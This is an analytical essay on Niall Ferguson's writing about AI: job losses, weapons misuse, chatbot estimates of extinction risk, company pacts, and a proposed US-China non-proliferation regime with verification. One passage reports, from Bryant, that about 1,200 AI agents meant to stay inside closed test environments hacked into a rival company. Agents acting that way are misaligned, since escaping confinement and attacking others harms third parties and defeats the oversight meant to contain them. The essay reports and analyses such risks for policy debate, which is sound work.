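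Ferguson gives economists' standard reply in the words of Greg Ip of The Wall Street Journal. New technology destroys some jobs, but it makes other workers more productive, creates new businesses, and lowers prices, which leaves people money to spend on other things. It has never by itself raised unemployment nationwide in American history. Ferguson also cites Seb Krier, who adds that people will keep a comparative advantage as long as a human and an AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. Ferguson answers that Krier does not say how long that will last.

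A better answer to Krier is that comparative advantage means a worker can always do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. A horse could still pull a cart in 1930, but its owner got rid of it because the work no longer earned enough to pay for its feed.

Unlike horses, people own property, vote and decide how many children to have, and a government can tax the owners of machines to support people whose work has lost its value. The comparison with horses is much more frightening for a world run by a superintelligence, which was Lowenstein's subject, than for a labour market under human laws. Ferguson moves between the two. He even suggests that birth rates are falling because people sense their own obsolescence, although birth rates in rich countries were falling decades before chatbots.

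The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 6 percent in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or 16 percent after adjusting for other factors. His critics think he is partly measuring the effect of interest rates.

Ferguson's opinion of his own prospects changed more than anything else. In 2023 he wrote that no existing AI could write a better biography of Kissinger than he could, partly because machines could not read many of the documents. By 2026 he found that Gemini wrote sophisticated historical articles very quickly and AI forecasters seemed to match the best human ones. He now thought it "quite plausible" that he was like a horse in the mid-twentieth century, made obsolete by machines.

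### Weapons for criminals

Ferguson thinks AI poses worse dangers than unemployment. He fears that it will let rogue regimes, criminals and psychopaths make new weapons or attack the national payments system. A leading technologist told him that a model without safeguards could quite easily design a "respiratory AIDS". That is one unnamed person's guess, but Ferguson has firmer evidence on computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic expected open-source models and uncontrolled actors to match Mythos within six to 18 months.

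In his August 2026 column *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson imagined a model running amok, at best emptying the accounts of a medium-sized bank and at worst escalating a cyberwar into a world war. He wrote that no earlier invention could replace humans altogether. He rejected Musk's prediction that AI would bring such abundance that work would become optional, like gardening, and thought AI's priorities were very unlikely to match people's.

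### "AIpocalypse Now"

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then published an essay calling on developers to slow down, accept outside evaluators and agree on common safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

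Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) treats this sudden agreement as a bad sign and the pause as a "nonrational decision". He tells readers they can ignore Coxon and Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 percent. People at Anthropic had been saying such things for years, he writes, and it used to help them raise money. He was persuaded instead by what people were asking the models to do and what the models could do in pursuit of a goal. In June, for example, Anthropic had reported that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations.

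Criminals may give a model harmful instructions, or a model may do harm nobody asked for, and these two dangers need different safeguards. Bryant's *The Perfect Apocalypse* (2026) describes a case from July in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to stay inside closed test environments hacked into a rival company.

### Asking the chatbots

Ferguson also asked five chatbots for the probability that AI would kill all humans within ten years. Grok answered about 2 percent, Kimi 1 to 5 percent, Claude well under 5 percent and ChatGPT about 10 percent. Gemini gave no estimate of its own but said leading researchers' views ranged from near zero to more than 50 percent. Ferguson concluded that the models themselves put the risk between "below 10 percent and above 50 percent". This is a mistake, because the 50 percent figure came from Gemini's summary of researchers' views, and no chatbot's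 own estimate was above about 10 percent.

Even the correct range is poor evidence. On the account of ChatGPT that Ferguson accepted in 2023, a chatbot's answer mostly reflects what people have already written on the question, adjusted by its maker's additional training. The five answers are not independent, and wording the question differently might have produced other numbers. The AI forecasters he admires have earned their reputation on questions that events soon settle, but nobody can build a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

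Ferguson suspected that the chatbots had reason to understate the risk. Their figures give this a little support. Claude's is lower than Hubinger's, and Grok's is lower than that of Musk, whose company makes Grok. Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) attributes to Musk an estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots will murder everyone. But Hubinger and Musk may simply be more pessimistic than most of the people whose writing the models learned from.

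Ferguson's practical point doesn't depend on the exact figure. He asks whether anyone would do something with such a high chance of killing them within ten years. Altman made a similar argument when he told the UN Security Council that even a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, according to Bryant's *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* (2026). A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify spending a great deal on prevention. But choosing a policy also requires knowing how much it would reduce the risk, and no chatbot's estimate of the total risk can tell us that.

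### Sacks's objection and Ferguson's remedy

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thought Amodei and Altman were acting in their own interest. According to Ferguson, Sacks argued that they wanted an exemption from antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and outside evaluators so they could police their competitors. He also argued that they faced enormous liability if their models enabled a major cyberattack. Sacks was content for them to slow down, but he thought demanding their preferred regulations in return would look like blackmail.

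Sacks has had some influence on policy. In May 2026 the White House postponed an order that would have let companies submit advanced models for federal review before release. Politico attributed the delay to Sacks's opposition. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June.

His suspicion is reasonable, and people who take the danger more seriously share some of it. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises governments to heed Anthropic's warning without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American companies. But a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary. Sacks's point about liability weakens his own case, since companies would have little reason to fear such lawsuits unless a massive attack were a real possibility.

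Ferguson's own remedy for the companies, in his June paper, is open to the same objection. He wants all of them to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because criminals, lunatics and adversaries are certain to use them. He thinks the companies should never have sold such models as cheap chatbots. Such an agreement among competitors is close to what Sacks calls a cartel, and the companies would probably need a law or an antitrust exemption to make it binding. Ferguson himself saw the problem when Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, which he described as a threat to its rivals.

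The agreement would make it harder for criminals to get the best models, at least until open-source developers caught up. It would not have prevented the July break-in, because those agents were supposed to be confined to test environments, and a ban on public release does not restrict what companies run there.

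## Ferguson's case for an AI agreement with China

Ferguson wanted détente with China before he connected it with AI. In a June 2022 Bloomberg column, he proposed to "dust off that dirty word détente and engage China", mainly because the United States might lose a war over Taiwan. He wrote that the American side had consistently lost the Pentagon's recent war games about Taiwan, and he doubted that the island could resist an invasion as stubbornly as Ukraine had. In Foreign Affairs in 2024, he defended Kissinger's détente of the 1970s as a way to compete with the Soviet Union while avoiding nuclear war, not as appeasement.

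Law & Liberty's *Two Kinds of Détente*, a reply to the 2022 column, called Ferguson "both very right and terribly wrong." The Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, republished it. The reply agreed that the United States was too weak to impose its will on Russia and China, but argued that détente had worked in the 1970s only because it bought time to rearm. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, missiles destroyed many Israeli planes and tanks. American analysts calculated that similar losses in Europe would wipe out US tactical air power within 17 days. Under Presidents Carter and Reagan, the federal government spent about 0.8 percent of GDP on building and testing prototypes, compared with 0.3 percent in 2022. In 1982 Israel used the new technology to destroy nearly 100 modern Soviet-built aircraft while losing one fighter.

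The reply is too harsh in dismissing Kissinger's arms control as "flummery", since buying time only works if no war breaks out in the meantime. But it raises a problem for Ferguson's later argument. If détente gives the weaker side time to catch up, then in AI it benefits China.

### From the two races to Taiwan

In his June 2026 working paper, Ferguson gives a different reason for détente. The United States now leads in the technology that matters most, and he thinks that lead is itself a danger. He also published a version in The Free Press, *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026).

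Ferguson begins with two unregulated races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. The government's centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top company earns. His list of nine things that might slow AI down includes shortages of chips, electricity and capital, but not regulation. American industries have accepted supervision before. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every nuclear utility in the country joined a common safety institute.

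Ferguson also wrote that for at least six months the United States would have Anthropic's Mythos, and perhaps an equally capable OpenAI model, while China had neither. He compared this lead to the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Xi might reasonably suppose that the Americans would strike before China finished its military build-up. Cyberattacks favour the side that moves first, at least for now, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all.

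American officials and companies have done little to calm this fear. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an "AI-first" fighting force, and in May Anthropic urged policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Ferguson thinks that newspapers exaggerated AI's role in the American and Israeli war against Iran, but that the reports still frightened America's adversaries.

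He then argues that a frightened China would try to get control of Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. China might not have to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to stop it, an idea Ferguson takes from the strategist Eyck Freymann. He argues that the old threat to destroy TSMC's factories after a Chinese takeover is no longer convincing because American AI depends on them. Ferguson thinks the crisis will come before Taiwan's election in January 2028, though most experts expect Xi to wait at least until then.

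The United States would enter such a crisis short of weapons and money. AI helped it hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, by the Pentagon's count, but the war ran down stocks of some munitions that will take many months to replace. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. Since 2024 the US government has spent more on interest than on defence, and interest is projected to reach twice the defence budget by 2036. Ferguson concludes that the United States must restrain itself, and that the United States and China should use their joint dominance of advanced AI to create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos.

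The weakest step in this argument is the one from China's supposed fear of a cyberattack to a move on Taiwan. Taking TSMC would not protect China from such an attack, because Mythos already exists and does not run on machines in Taiwan. A crisis over the island would also give Washington its best reason to use such a weapon. Control of TSMC would help China in a longer race, by cutting American companies off from the chips for later models over several years, but it would be a poor defence against an attack this year.

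The history of the American atomic monopoly gives Ferguson some support. Stalin did not attack the United States in those years, but in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, an exposed outpost that the Americans had promised to hold. Freymann's customs scheme would be a similar move. However, Stalin was mainly reacting to Western plans for Germany, so the blockade doesn't show that fear of a first strike drives a weaker power to act.

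Ferguson also overstates the American lead. He writes as though the United States already had eleven times China's computing power, but in the Anthropic statement he quotes, that figure depends on the United States tightening its export restrictions. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies around 10 percent, which is still a very large lead.

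### What he adds to Kissinger's plan

Ferguson presents his proposal as what Kissinger recommended in the last year of his life. The two plans share the premise that two countries that dominate a dangerous technology both want to keep it from everyone else, but they differ on most of the details.

| | Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | Ferguson, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | No particular capability | The spread of models at the level of Mythos |
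| Who moves first | Both presidents, in a private conversation | The United States, by restraining itself |
| Companies | Stress tests before release and other mandatory safeguards | A binding pact to stop releasing ever more advanced models |
| How to negotiate | Expert advisers, then formal talks | No procedure |
| Who checks | An agency like the nuclear inspectorate | Nobody |

Ferguson's proposal improves on Kissinger and Allison's earlier plan by naming a level of capability and by paying attention to American conduct. Kissinger and Allison wrote as if the two governments faced a common danger from outside, whereas Ferguson recognizes that one government may see the other as the danger.

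But Ferguson's proposal doesn't fit the problem he describes. A non-proliferation regime keeps a weapon from third parties, whereas Ferguson is worried about China's fear of the United States. The treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and asked the rest not to acquire any. If a similar regime for AI began while only American companies had models like Mythos, China would be among the countries asked not to acquire them, and signing would mean giving up its chance to escape the weakness that frightens it. A regime that began after China had caught up would be a bargain between equals, much like the Soviet one.

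### Would China negotiate from behind?

Ferguson recognizes that the Soviet precedent complicates his case. He writes that Moscow was not ready to discuss arms limitation until it had caught up, but that China needs to discuss it now "precisely because it is behind". The weaker side is vulnerable to attack, so it should want limits on the stronger side.

That gives China a reason to negotiate, but it may still refuse. Stalin had the same reason in 1946, when his country was devastated and had no bomb, yet he rejected the Baruch Plan. A weaker state may fear that an agreement will keep it behind and that inspectors will discover how weak it is. It may also expect to catch up, as the Soviet Union did three years later. Xi has some grounds to expect the same, since Anthropic itself thought others would soon match Mythos, although the Americans would presumably have something better by then.

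China's record on nuclear weapons also counts against Ferguson's reasoning. Beijing has been behind the United States for as long as it has had the bomb, so by his reasoning it should have been eager for talks on limits. Instead it has resisted them, apparently until it reaches parity. Ferguson does not explain why the same government would behave differently over AI.

There is a better case for his conclusion than the one he makes. The superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968, although he says they reached no such agreements until the 1970s. At the time, the Soviet Union was still behind in long-range missiles or only just catching up, and neither agreement stopped it from catching up. A weaker power may therefore accept limits that leave it free to close the gap, and negotiators could look for similar limits on AI. China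 also has more to bargain with than Stalin did. Ferguson notes that it is not behind in generating electricity or in how fast it builds data centres, and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

*The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) describes an American debate stuck between people who want full treaties and people who think talks will get nowhere unless the Chinese are desperate. Singer thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious because the two countries do not yet agree on which risks are most serious. But he also warns that rules covering only what they can agree on today might soon be obsolete, and that doing nothing would be worse. Ferguson belongs to neither camp. Like the second, he thinks weakness gives Beijing its motive to talk, but he wants Washington to reassure Beijing rather than press it harder.

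Others, such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose negotiating at all. They start from the premise that AI could significantly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. If they are right about the stakes, the side that cheated on an agreement would gain a great deal, and a treaty without good inspection would be reckless. But high stakes also make an unlimited race dangerous, so their argument supports the need for verification more strongly than it supports rejecting arms control.

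Some critics doubt the race itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the idea to the 2021 report of Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it describes as "stacked with industry insiders". Chatham House warned in September 2026 against using Anthropic's alarm as a pretext for escalating the rivalry with Beijing. If companies with a stake in AI talked Washington into racing, the United States could slow down without waiting for a treaty. But the companies did not invent China's part in the race, since its State Council published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

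Anthropic's own statements show how hard it is to separate restraint in AI from competition with China. The company withheld Mythos from general release in April 2026, then asked the US government to lock in a lead over China. By June it was urging its competitors towards arms control for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) called the proposed regime unprecedented. A Chinese official who read both statements could fairly wonder whether arms control was another means to that lead.

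### The October article

Ferguson returned to the subject in Foreign Affairs on 20 October 2026, with Schmidt and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute. They argue that the United States and China have become a new kind of empire. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarizes the argument as saying that whoever controls the best models gains influence over science, production, culture and eventually advanced thought in other countries, much as silver sustained Habsburg Spain. Countries that depend on these models can't inspect them, and the supplier can change the price or cut off access overnight.

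The three authors write that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to an enemy, so the decisive question may be which country can afford the AI race rather than which first builds an AI that matches people at most tasks. They describe a trilemma in which a great power can have only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare at home. A Chinese translation, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), puts American interest payments in 2024 at about $881 billion and defence spending at $874 billion. The translators cautioned readers that calling China an empire reflected Western ideological bias, but thought the analysis worth studying.

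Andrew Watt, who writes about economics on Substack, objects that debt doesn't crush a government that borrows in its own currency. He thinks the authors confuse financial claims with real resources. His objection weakens Ferguson's rule about interest and defence, but a simpler version of the argument still holds. Electricity, engineers and factories used for data centres and weapons can't be used for anything else, however a government pays for them. A shared wish to save these resources may be a more dependable motive for an agreement than China's fear of attack, because it doesn't require either side to admit weakness.

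Another example in the article weakens the comparison with the atomic monopoly. When the Royal Navy launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its existing fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to compete on almost level terms. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914. If the next advance in AI could wipe out the American lead in the same way, Beijing has a reason to wait for it instead of accepting limits now.

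On arms control, the three authors propose to restrict models whose abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biological design exceed set limits, and to make companies meet a threshold before release. This is closer to Kissinger and Allison's stress tests than to the complete halt on stronger public models that Ferguson wanted in June. The three also concede that supervision would be difficult, a problem Ferguson did not address in his paper.

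### What each side could check

Kissinger and Allison thought AI would be hard to inspect because its essence is "conceptual". Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Training the largest models takes big data centres full of specialized chips, which inspectors could find and count, but it is much harder to tell what the chips are computing or how capable the resulting model is. A company may also admit an auditor because the law requires it, while a government would hesitate to let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre.

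Nuclear negotiators once faced a similar choice. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests differed only in the number of yearly inspections on Soviet soil. Washington wanted seven and Moscow would allow three. They never agreed on a number. That August they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

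Publicly releasing an AI model is like testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere. Anyone can see when a company posts a model for download, so a ban on publishing models above some level of danger would be fairly easy to verify. Secret training would remain as hard to detect as a small underground test. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) also single out release in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, and note that laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

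The rule would have to come soon, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, on 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers needed to run the model on one's own machines. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

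Moonshot's decision shows that a Chinese company will give up some capability for safety without a treaty. A treaty's effect would depend heavily on where negotiators set the limit, since a limit of 85 percent on that test would have allowed the model and one of 50 percent would have blocked it. People who download a model can also train it further and may restore the capability its maker removed. Ferguson points out that those who copy a model will lack the computing power that American companies can put behind theirs. That would reduce the scale of their attacks, but by his own account an attacker needs only one flaw.

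### Talks and pauses

The two governments have discussed AI, but not limits of this kind. Biden and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI when they met in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The contacts became more frequent under Trump. Ferguson doubted that the Beijing summit of May 2026 had reassured Xi. After another summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and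 that China's government, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements.

Ferguson was therefore right that China would talk while it was behind. But an incident channel requires no sacrifice from the weaker side and may protect it, and a promise of human control does not limit what either side can build. China has not yet had to decide whether to accept a limit on its models.

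The companies have moved a little further towards what Ferguson wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not release new frontier models, which are among the most capable, to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. The decision is temporary and applies to only one company, but Ferguson asked all of them for this kind of restraint.

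Under Ferguson's pact among the companies, Anthropic could still build stronger models and share them with selected American organizations, as it did with Mythos. Criminals would find these models harder to get, and so would the Chinese, who would know only that their rival had something powerful that it was not showing them. The pact could therefore deepen the fear that Ferguson's détente is supposed to relieve, unless Washington told Beijing what the withheld models could do and how it meant to use them.
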